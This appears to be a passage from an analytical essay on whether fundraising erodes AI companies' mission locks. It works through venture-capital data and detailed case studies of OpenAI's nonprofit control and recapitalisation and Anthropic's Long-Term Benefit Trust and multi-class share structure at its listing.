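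*Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms That Go Public?* (Broughman and Fried, 2020) tested how often founders regain control. The study covered 18,809 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1990 and 2012. About 10% had listed by the end of that period, and Broughman and Fried hand-collected data on a random sample of 652 of those that had listed. To estimate a founder's chances of regaining control at the time of the first investment, they used the 11,104 start-ups funded before 2003, because these had had time to list, find a buyer or fail.

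| | Listed companies, at listing | Listed companies, three years later | Founder's chance at first funding | Chance of also keeping it for three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A founder is chief executive | 41% | 21% | 6% | 3% |
| A founder is chief executive and the founders have at least 30% of the votes | 7% | 2.5% | 1% | 0.4% |

Many founders lost their position because their company left the stock market. This had happened to 235 of the 652 companies after three years, often because another company had bought them. Founders who had made more money for their venture capitalists were no more likely to have control at the listing.

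Broughman and Fried conclude that few founders would put much weight on such a remote chance when accepting money, though they acknowledge that some may be overconfident enough to do so. But venture capital investment rose to more than $60 billion a year in 2014–2016, when listings had become rare, which is evidence against the idea that founders need the prospect of a listing.

These findings weaken Black and Gilson's theory more than they support the ratchet argument. The theory requires founders to gain control, but a mission lock benefits even if investors only lose their special rights. The founder and the venture capitalists can both lose power when a company goes public. A trust that elects directors would then face fewer vetoes, whoever was chief executive.

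Founders also keep more control now than most of those in the sample did. Only 5% of the sample's 652 companies had dual-class shares when they listed, compared with 41% of the technology companies in Ritter's count for 2015 to 2025. Founders in the sample held an average of 24% of the votes at dual-class companies and 10% at the others.

Founders' share of the votes can even grow after a company goes public. Google's founders had about 38% of the votes when the company listed in 2004 and 57% a year later. Broughman and Fried assume that other holders of high-vote shares sold them, which converted those shares into ordinary ones. Suppose that founders hold 30 shares with ten votes each, early investors hold 50 shares of the same kind, and the public holds 20 shares with one vote each. The founders have 37% of the votes. If the early investors sell 35 of their shares and these drop to one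 vote each, the founders have 59% of the votes without buying any shares.

A stock market listing does not reverse concessions that weaken the mission lock itself. Suppose that in a weak year a company gives an investor a veto and also cuts the number of directors its trust elects from three out of five to one. The veto ends when the company lists, but the trust still elects only one director. To restore the other two, the company would have to amend its charter again, and the new shareholders would probably vote against the change. They bought their shares at a price that reflected a weak trust, so they would lose money if it became stronger.

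### When the ratchet holds, slips or reverses

Concessions do not have to be permanent for the ratchet to be a serious problem. Suppose that each round carries a 10% chance that investors will weaken an intact lock, and that a weakened lock has some fixed chance of being restored in each later round:

| Chance of restoration per round | Chance the lock is weak after ten rounds | Chance in the very long run |
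|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 100% |
| 2% | 60% | 83% |
| 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% | 25% |

A 2% chance of restoring the mission lock hardly helps over ten rounds. With a 30% chance, the lock is weak only a quarter of the time, and an observer could infer little about its future from a single failure.

How likely a company is to take back a concession depends on what it conceded. An investor's own veto or board seat is relatively easy to reverse, because it may end when the company goes public or the investor sells its shares. If the right ends before the investor has used it to change the mission lock, the company recovers what it conceded. A company can bring this about by going public, repaying the investor, or waiting until several other investors want to replace it.

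Concessions are hardest to reverse when the terms of the mission lock have changed and the company still needs money. Restoring those terms takes someone with both the power and a reason to do it. Founders who hold a majority of the votes and still believe in the mission might qualify, as might a regulator with authority over a charity's assets. Trustees who have lost their seats lack the power, even if they object. Guardians' consent is therefore more valuable before a concession than after it.

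The parties can also agree in advance that a concession will end. For example, an investor might get a board seat only until the company has two years of cash in reserve. Venture capital contracts already contain many such conditions, and 73% of the rounds Kaplan and Stromberg studied made at least one right or payment depend on later events. But conditions on board seats were less common. About a fifth of the contracts shifted board seats if the company missed a payment it owed investors, and only one of the 213 linked them to the company's financial results.

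## OpenAI: what changed with each round of funding

People cite OpenAI more than any other company to support the capital ratchet argument. In 2019 OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of the business and limited what investors could earn. By the end of 2025 it had removed the limit, but the nonprofit still chose the company's directors.

| Step | Sum | What funders asked for | What changed in control or mission terms | Does a document tie the change to the money? |
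|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, from 2015 | $130.5m | No stake or return | Nothing | – |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | Not announced | A limited chance of profit | Investors could own part of the business, under nonprofit control | Yes |
| Microsoft, 2019 and 2023 | $1bn, then $10bn | Preferred status in commercialising the technology | No votes, but later a non-voting observer on the board | Only for the licensing |
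| October 2024 round | $6.6bn | A simpler capital structure, or their money back with interest | A plan to end nonprofit control | Yes for the capital structure, no for control |
| SoftBank's round, spring 2025 | $40bn, up to $30bn of it from SoftBank | A restructuring by the end of the year | OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control | Yes for the restructuring, no for control |
| Recapitalisation, October 2025 | No new round | Ordinary shares | Profit caps ended and the nonprofit kept control | Yes for the shares |
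| Round closed in March 2026 | $122bn promised | A stock market listing before Amazon pays $35bn | None reported | – |
| Round still open in December 2026 | About $11bn of up to $20bn | A lower price | None reported | – |

### Capped profits and Microsoft's money

OpenAI had no shareholders before 2019, so it did not need a mission lock against them. It created one when it began taking investors' money. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, cites the cost of compute as the reason it turned to investors. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

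The first investors in the new company could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI also announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the company, and that those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. According to the lawyers' letter, the company also warned investors that it might never make a profit and had no obligation to.

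This step fits the first premise of the ratchet argument, because the cost of compute drove the change, but not the third, because the investors accepted restrictions and took no control from the nonprofit.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became the preferred partner for commercialising OpenAI's technology. The arrangement excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license any technology if licensing it would harm the mission. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in early 2023. It never had a vote on the nonprofit's board, although it had a non-voting observer for less than a year, until July 2024.

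OpenAI negotiated the profit caps separately with later investors. Altman said in 2021 that the cap on new investments was in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects public statements. Later investors also paid more for their stakes, so the fall from 100 times their investment to under 10 doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI gained bargaining power. If the share price has risen tenfold, a new investor with a cap of 10 reaches it at the same share price as an early investor with a cap of 100.

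The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 10 would reach 62 after ten years and 383 after twenty, so it would eventually restrict very little. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change. If the reports were right, OpenAI was already loosening the financial part of its mission lock before anyone proposed ending nonprofit control.

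Weiss doubts that profit caps do much to restrain a strategic investor such as Microsoft, because it can also earn money through other dealings with the company. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If Microsoft makes a 10% margin on those sales, it will earn $25 billion that a cap on its shares would not have limited.

### The rounds that came with conditions

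The best evidence for the ratchet comes from OpenAI's own legal documents. In an April 2025 court filing quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, the company said that investors in its recent rounds had "insisted on conditions". If OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure, some could withdraw funding commitments and others could take their money back with interest. A month later, its lawyers wrote to California that many potential investors had declined to invest because of the structure, and that the investments OpenAI did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

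OpenAI had a motive to stress these demands, since it was trying to persuade a court and a regulator that it had to restructure. But press reporting also supports its account. A person with knowledge of the deal told Fortune (2025) that SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, could cut its contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. OpenAI would then have been free to seek other investors to make up the difference.

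If SoftBank had used this option and the 2024 investors had all asked for repayment, OpenAI would have been $16.6 billion worse off before interest, which is more than its 2025 revenue.

SoftBank's threat to withhold money was much more believable than the 2024 investors' threat to ask for theirs back. The 2024 investors had bought in at a valuation of $157 billion, and SoftBank's round valued the company at $260 billion before the new money. A stake that cost $1 billion was therefore worth about $1.7 billion, and few investors would give that up for $1 billion plus interest. They might have done so if OpenAI's value had collapsed without the restructuring. SoftBank, however, only had to keep $10 billion it had not yet paid.

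OpenAI (2024) announced its restructuring plan in December, between the two rounds. A public benefit corporation would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The company explained that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted by The News International).

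A company can sell ordinary shares with uncapped returns and still let a nonprofit appoint its directors. The investors' known conditions concerned the capital structure, but OpenAI also planned to end nonprofit control.

### The case against the first plan

*Not for Private Gain*, an open letter of April 2025, criticized this gap between what investors had asked for and what OpenAI proposed. The signatories included Hart and Zingales, who developed the theory of amoral drift, and ten former OpenAI employees. They addressed the letter to the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is headquartered, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

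The letter mainly argues that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one means to that end. Control over a leading AI company serves that purpose directly, so no sum of money for hospitals or schools could replace it. The letter compares the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

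OpenAI had argued that it needed the new structure to compete. The signatories replied that making OpenAI more competitive helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI wins, and that the best reason to think so was OpenAI's duty to the public, which the plan would remove. They also pointed to OpenAI's charter, which commits it to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to AGI first.

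They also did not accept that investors' interests required the change. The nonprofit's board could already consider those interests whenever doing so helped the mission. The plan would only add permission to consider them at the mission's expense.

In May, OpenAI's lawyers argued for restructuring in reply to a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They warned that unless OpenAI raised more capital, better-funded companies with no charitable purpose would overtake it. Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google up to $75 billion.

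This is a reasonable argument, since a charity gains little from controlling a company that no longer matters. But it supports ending the profit caps much better than ending nonprofit control, an idea OpenAI had already given up when the lawyers wrote.

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI also cited its talks with them and advice from civic leaders.

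A bid from Musk may also have made the original plan less attractive. In February 2025 he offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, and OpenAI called the offer a sham. A charity that gives up control of a valuable business has to show that it got a fair price, and a rival offer, even an insincere one, makes a low price harder to defend. The lawyers argued that the bid was irrelevant because control was no longer changing hands.

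### What the nonprofit gave up and kept

The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, exchanged its old claims on profits for about 26% of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft got 27% (Virginia Business, *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, 2025), and employees and other investors held the rest.

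Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to a combined $1 trillion. OpenAI has not published the real total, and the example leaves out a smaller capped stake the nonprofit also held.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5tn | Nothing | $130bn |
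| $1.35tn | $350bn | $351bn |
| $5tn | $4tn | $1.3tn |

The nonprofit does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it is spectacularly successful. The caps were meant for the second case, in which AGI produces enormous wealth that would otherwise go to a few investors. The nonprofit also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover part of the loss.

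The Foundation's stake has since shrunk. It would own about 22% if it has neither bought nor sold shares and all the money promised in the 2026 round arrives. That would be worth roughly $275 billion at the valuation OpenAI is seeking. New shares for staff would reduce its stake further.

Dilution has not reduced the Foundation's power over the board, which comes from a separate class of stock called Class N. The two attorneys general made their approval depend on a list of commitments. The most important, from the Delaware statement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, are these:

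- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission.
- The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
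- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must stay off the company's board.
- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of mission, a change of control or a material cut in its Class N rights.

The third commitment is stricter than the law on public benefit corporations but narrower than OpenAI's 2019 promise to put the mission before profit in every decision. Directors may now weigh shareholders' returns when deciding, for example, what to charge or whom to serve, as long as no safety or security issue is involved.

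OpenAI also made concessions on AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's contract excluded them. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and expanded them to cover models developed after AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider and any rights to OpenAI's consumer devices.

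Shareholders cannot vote away the Class N powers, however many shares they own. The weak point is the Foundation's own board, which may decide to give up the shares. California would have three weeks to examine such a decision and could go to court, but its agreement gives it no automatic veto. The agreement ends only if both sides consent.

Both sets of terms call the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole", but not its power to remove them. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

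Critics doubt that the Foundation will use these powers. Most of its directors may also sit on the company's board, where they have to consider shareholders. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, but it was reversed within days. The *November update* to the open letter Not for Private Gain is more positive about the terms. It contrasts them with the original plan for a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety, and welcomes the attorneys general's promises to keep watching.

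### What Musk's lawsuit left open

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, claiming it had betrayed its nonprofit mission. He asked the court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion.

Musk lost his suit against OpenAI in May 2026 after a three-week trial. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury took about two hours to find that he had sued after a three-year limit had passed. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the case, and that Musk said he would appeal.

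The time limit is a particular problem if a lock erodes gradually. Each concession may look too small to be worth a lawsuit, and the deadline for challenging the early ones may pass before the pattern is clear. Donors also have few other ways to act. In 2025, California's attorney general refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf. For now, the lock depends mainly on the Foundation's directors and on two elected officials, whose successors may care less about it.

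### Who wanted the lock loosened

In the ratchet argument, investors caused the changes at OpenAI, but other people wanted some of them too. OpenAI's employees also had capped returns. In its April 2025 court filing, the company stated that its competitors could all offer conventional equity, which attracts current and prospective staff as well as investors. Investors' conditions are the better documented cause, and they came with deadlines. But even if OpenAI had paid for its compute from revenue, it would still have faced pressure from the labour market and might have dropped the caps to recruit researchers.

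OpenAI's investors did not mention ending nonprofit control in their published conditions, so OpenAI may have proposed it because its executives wanted it. Managers who answer to a charity can lose their jobs for reasons unrelated to the company's profits, as Altman briefly did. Reports also conflicted on whether he would receive shares in the new company, and he denied that he would get 7%. Alternatively, investors may have asked for the change privately. In its announcement, OpenAI complained that the old structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the mission, which sounds like an investor's objection.

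Investors seem not to have required an end to the nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of its plan in May 2025, and less than a year later Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised it $110 billion. An investor who insisted on removing the nonprofit would presumably have stayed away. But these investors may have expected the nonprofit to interfere very little, in which case its survival is weaker evidence of how much interference they would tolerate.

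Rivalry with other companies is part of the ratchet argument rather than an alternative to it, because rivalry raises the amount of money a company needs. OpenAI needed billions largely because Google, Meta and others were spending billions, and its lawyers gave this as the reason for both the 2019 and the 2025 restructurings.

A company can also drop its mission lock without any known demand from investors. Musk founded xAI as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, and CNBC reported in August 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. The News International still described xAI as a benefit corporation in December 2024, and OpenAI's lawyers did so in May 2025.

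Musk controlled xAI, and no charity or trust had to agree to the change. The comparison is imperfect because xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, and new investors could have asked for the change, though nobody has reported that they did. The safer inference is that a founder can quickly and quietly remove a lock that has no independent guardian. OpenAI's plan, by contrast, had to get through a year of review by two attorneys general.

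### Larger sums and no further concessions

OpenAI's concessions do not appear to have simply grown with the amount of money it raised. Its largest round closed in March 2026, with $122 billion promised at a valuation of $852 billion, and there are no reports of changes to the Foundation's powers. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Closes Record $122 Billion Funding Round at $852 Billion Valuation*, Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each. The investors got about 14% of the company, almost the same as the 13% sold in SoftBank's round a year earlier.

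Investors may have stopped asking because they already had what they wanted. The caps were gone, they owned ordinary shares, and the nonprofit was not obstructing them. On this reading, the ratchet stopped once investors had the terms they cared about. Or they may have wanted more but known that any change to the mission or the Class N shares would bring back the attorneys general. The difference matters for a company in trouble, because investors who are merely content may start asking again if they begin to lose money.

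The 2026 round came with one large condition. *OpenAI Secures Record-Breaking Funding of $122 Billion as IPO Countdown Begins*, published by the broker TMGM, reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public, with an effective deadline at the end of 2028. A listing need not weaken the Foundation. But if buyers objected to the Foundation's powers when OpenAI tried to list, refusing to change them could cost OpenAI both Amazon's $35 billion and the proceeds of the share sale.

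OpenAI filed a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). By September, Altman was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). The listing is now planned for the first half of 2027. The public version of the filing should show whether those who invested from 2024 to 2026 hold vetoes or other contractual rights that the press has not reported.

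## Anthropic: what changed with each round of funding

Critics of the capital ratchet argument cite Anthropic more often than any other company. By the time it filed to list its shares, investors had invested $141 billion and could elect one of its seven directors. They lost that right when the company went public, while the trust that protects its mission kept the right to elect four.

| Step | What investors got | What happened to the trust's power |
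|---|---|---|
| First rounds, 2021–2022 | Preferred stock, much of it without votes | There was no trust yet |
| 2023 round | One director, elected by voting preferred stock | The trust got a share whose power over the board would grow |
| Amazon and Google, from 2023 | Large stakes without general votes | Their money brought the trust's majority closer |
| Charter terms of February 2026 | Still one director | Right to elect four of seven directors |
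| $65bn round, May 2026 | No reported change | No reported change |
| Listing, November 2026 | One vote per share or none, and no director of their own | Still four of seven, but founders got 50.1% of the general vote |

### Fundraising that strengthened the trust

Anthropic's first investors had little formal control. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, led the first round in 2021. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX supplied most of the money for the second in 2022, but the shares it received carried no votes. When FTX went bankrupt later that year, its creditors had a large stake in Anthropic but no say in how it was run.

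In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it describes as an independent body of five people who choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The charter tied this growth to time and fundraising, with the majority due by 2027 at the latest, and sooner if the company raised $6 billion.

If Anthropic had raised $1.5 billion a year from 2023, it would have reached $6 billion in 2027, and the fundraising trigger would have made no difference. If it had raised $6 billion in the first year, the trust could have gained its majority up to three years early. The faster its compute bill grew, the sooner Anthropic would have to raise the money and the sooner investors would lose the power to choose most of the board.

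This is the opposite of what the ratchet argument predicts, and it worked because Anthropic made the promise early. In 2023, investors could already know how later investment would affect the trust, so anyone who disliked that effect had to negotiate a change to the charter or not invest. A company that waits until it needs $65 billion before proposing such a rule would have a harder time getting investors to accept it.

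The trigger had a limited effect, though. Six billion dollars is about 4% of what Anthropic had raised by October 2026, and the rest of the money did not further increase the trust's share of the board. The rule therefore protected the mission lock during the company's early growth but would not affect what happens in a future shortage.

### When the trust got its majority

The trust was slow to use its growing power. Two of its original trustees left between December 2023 and April 2024, and it did not replace them quickly. In 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion in a single round, more than twice the trigger. According to Zinner, the trust has had its present right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

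The trust's directors became an actual majority of the board that April, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces the announcement of 14 April. Narasimhan joined three other directors in trust seats: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Jay Kreps, a software executive.

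The trust's majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled the seat in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter then in force. That left three trust directors out of six. If they had voted together against the other three, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have broken the tie under that charter, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

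Nobody has reported a vote in which the trust's directors overruled the founders. The majority may still have influenced decisions, because managers who expect to lose a vote often avoid holding it. But the trustees left a seat empty for months before a record share sale, which suggests that they did not expect a confrontation.

The trust also had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. The notice gave its directors time to object, but they could stop the action only if they had enough votes.

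### What the investors gave up

Preferred investors had one director before the listing, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, the venture capital firm that led the 2023 round. Earlier versions of the charter gave this director more power than one vote in seven. According to loops, they required either the investors' director or 61% of the board, which is five directors on a full board of seven, to approve certain matters listed in a private agreement. The four directors chosen by the trust therefore could not approve such a matter without a founder or the investors' director.

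By September 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule. The investors' director could still object to some new share issues, such as those for employee stock plans, and her objection would trigger clauses protecting earlier investors from dilution. Other rights may have remained in a separate investors' rights agreement.

Even with the old veto, investors got very little control for their money. In Ewens and Malenko's data on ordinary start-ups, investors controlled more than 60% of boards by the fourth round. When Anthropic raised its $65 billion Series H in May 2026, its investors elected 14% of the board.

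The largest outside shareholders had even less formal power. Fortune (2026) reported from court documents that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic in mid-2026, under a contract that capped its stake at 15%. In April, Google had promised to invest up to $40 billion more, which would have bought about 4% of the company at its May valuation, so the cap could have limited how much of that money went into shares.

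In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders would get extra votes for the first time. A month later Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), which cites further reporting by The Information. The change was modeled on a similar arrangement for the founders of Palantir, a data company.

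Investors were asked to vote away most of their influence, and the listing went ahead on those terms. They probably agreed because a listing would let them sell their shares at a valuation about 50% higher than in May, and keeping one seat out of seven was hardly worth a delay. Once the company was listed, any investor who distrusted the founders could also leave. It isn't public whether any shareholder received anything in return for agreeing.

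The board changed as follows:

| Who elects the directors | October 2026 | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4, one seat vacant | 4 |
| Ordinary shareholders | 2 (Dario and Daniela Amodei) | 3, with the founders holding a majority of the vote |
| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 (Yasmin Razavi) | None |

According to Zinner's account of the final prospectus, the trust and the general vote fill all seven seats, so the preferred investors no longer have one. Razavi could remain a director, but the founders would now decide whether to re-elect her. Black and Gilson's theory predicts that investors lose their special rights when a company lists. In this case, the founders gained what the investors lost, and the trust gained nothing.

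Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. If the founders hold that approval power, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, the same number as the founders elect.

### Five classes of share

Anthropic has divided ownership and control among five classes of stock. The table uses information from the cover of its October prospectus, Zinner, and Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

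| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, one share | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
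| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's Class N stock removes power from large investors. It is unrelated to OpenAI's Class N stock, which gives OpenAI's nonprofit its power over the board. Amazon has 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, before a slight dilution from the underwriters' extra shares. Together they own 28% of the economic rights but have no general votes. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A and the buyer gets the votes. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, in Class N shares, into a fund for public benefit.

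Fundraising dilutes the votes of the ten-vote shares that founders of other technology companies hold, but it can't dilute those of the Class F share. The founders in the earlier example fell from 98% of the votes to 87% over three rounds, while the Class F share always has 50.1%. If the Class A shares have 10 billion votes between them, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and if the company issues another 10 billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes double too.

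The founders also own about 240 million shares of Class A stock each. These shares total roughly 9% of the company and bring the founders' combined vote to around 57%. According to the filing, other shareholders' votes will usually not affect the result.

Those votes can matter when a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, because its votes are then split in the same proportion as those of the Class A holders. If 60% of the Class A votes are for a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes count for it too, and the proposal passes.

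The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with under 2% of the company and at least 50.1% of the general vote. They could also keep some of the votes on the donated shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes two irrevocable proxies, included in the exhibits to the filing, that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by charities. The donations would remove much of the founders' financial reason to weaken the mission, but the founders would also bear very little of the loss if they used their votes badly.

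Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an old defence against takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. If each group contained one of the three seats that ordinary shareholders elect, a hostile buyer with most of the votes would need three annual meetings to win all three, and would still face four directors chosen by the trust.

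### What the trust can and cannot do

Popular AI notes from the filing that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. It chooses directors and gives advice. OpenAI's nonprofit has more direct power because its safety committee can halt a model's release. To halt a release, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected, or replace them.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. Shareholders have no part in this, so a trustee who displeases investors can stay on as long as the other trustees approve. But the trustees must tell the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint anyone, so Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, learns of the choice in advance as a member of that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the committee,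 but she can serve because Nasdaq exempts companies with a controlling holder, and the trust counts as one because of its power over the board.

Four trustees were serving in late October, and the fifth seat was vacant. The chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It is easier to see that the trustees are independent than that they can judge a dangerous model, particularly as half of them had served for less than six months when the company listed.

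### Who could remove the trust

The trust's original rules let a supermajority of shareholders act without the trustees' consent, which is the kill switch that Fried and Reiter favour. The trust's designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

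The threshold started at 75% and later rose to 85%. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* dates the end of the 75% rule to November 2025. An automated check on that site found that until then there was also a second route, which required majorities of the founders and of the preferred stock. If that is right, investors in the early years did not need 75% of all the votes if they had the support of a majority of the founders, who might have agreed if the company desperately needed cash.

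Selling non-voting shares made the trust harder to remove under these rules. Suppose 28 of a company's 100 shares have no votes, the proportion that Amazon and Google now own. An 85% threshold then applies to the other 72, so anyone with more than 10.8 shares can block a change. If all 100 shares had votes, blocking would take more than 15.

The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote, leaving 49.9% for all the Class A shares together. If an 85% rule counted that vote as it now stands, nobody could remove the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 points to remove it, or about 70% of the Class A vote, and they hold some of those shares themselves. Under a 75% rule, they would need about half of the Class A vote.

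But by September 2026 the shareholder override was not in the charter. The only mechanism that loops found there was for turning the trust's share into ordinary stock, and it required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any way around the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still private.

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is the most important claim about the new structure because, if it is correct, overruling the trust now requires the consent of two groups inside the company instead of broad support among shareholders.

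Other accounts of Class E fit the claim but don't prove it. Popular AI describes it as a vote on "specified protections", and The Information reported before the filing that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some issues. Class E is an extra safeguard if changing the trust requires the trustees' consent as well as the founders' and employees', but it is a way to remove the trust if the founders and employees can act without the trustees. Mowshowitz reads it the second way. Anthropic has always wanted a failsafe against its trustees, and it would be odd to drop that just before listing.

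Employees would be an unreliable check on the founders. Class E stock has no financial value and disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival, but most holders presumably own ordinary shares too, and they could lose a great deal of money if a trust stopped a profitable model. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman after his dismissal in 2023, and most of the directors who had removed him soon left, as Stokel-Walker recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given the same kind of coalition of executives and staff a formal vote.

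On the other hand, Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than its shareholders do, and many could find work elsewhere if they thought the founders had abandoned the mission. At a minimum, outside investors cannot easily buy their way into this group, because Class E excludes anyone who does not work at Anthropic.

Anthropic's filing also provides for the trust's share to end or pass to someone else. KSL reports that even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. As in any public benefit corporation, those provisions leave directors a lot of discretion.

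### What is still private

On 22 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the terms of the trust were largely hidden, even though Anthropic's executives were already presenting the company to prospective investors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carries the article in German. Four days after the *Journal*'s report, Anthropic filed the trust, founder and investors' rights agreements as exhibits to its prospectus, so investors could read them before buying shares.

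Some gaps remain in the evidence. The charter that loops examined referred to a voting agreement, which might have bound the trust to choose directors in particular ways, but the agreement does not appear in Rijo's inventory of the exhibits. Such agreements usually end when a company lists, so it may no longer matter, though it could explain how investors and founders shaped the board before then. Anthropic has blacked out many commercial terms in its contracts with suppliers. The trust has no duty to publish reports, so outsiders will learn about its decisions mostly from changes to the board.

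### Two readings of the listing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. That sale came to $93.5 billion, and the $26 billion private sale of non-voting stock brought the total to nearly $120 billion. About $2 billion of the total went to existing shareholders who sold shares. None of the buyers got a board seat or a veto with their shares, and the existing investors lost the board seat they had.

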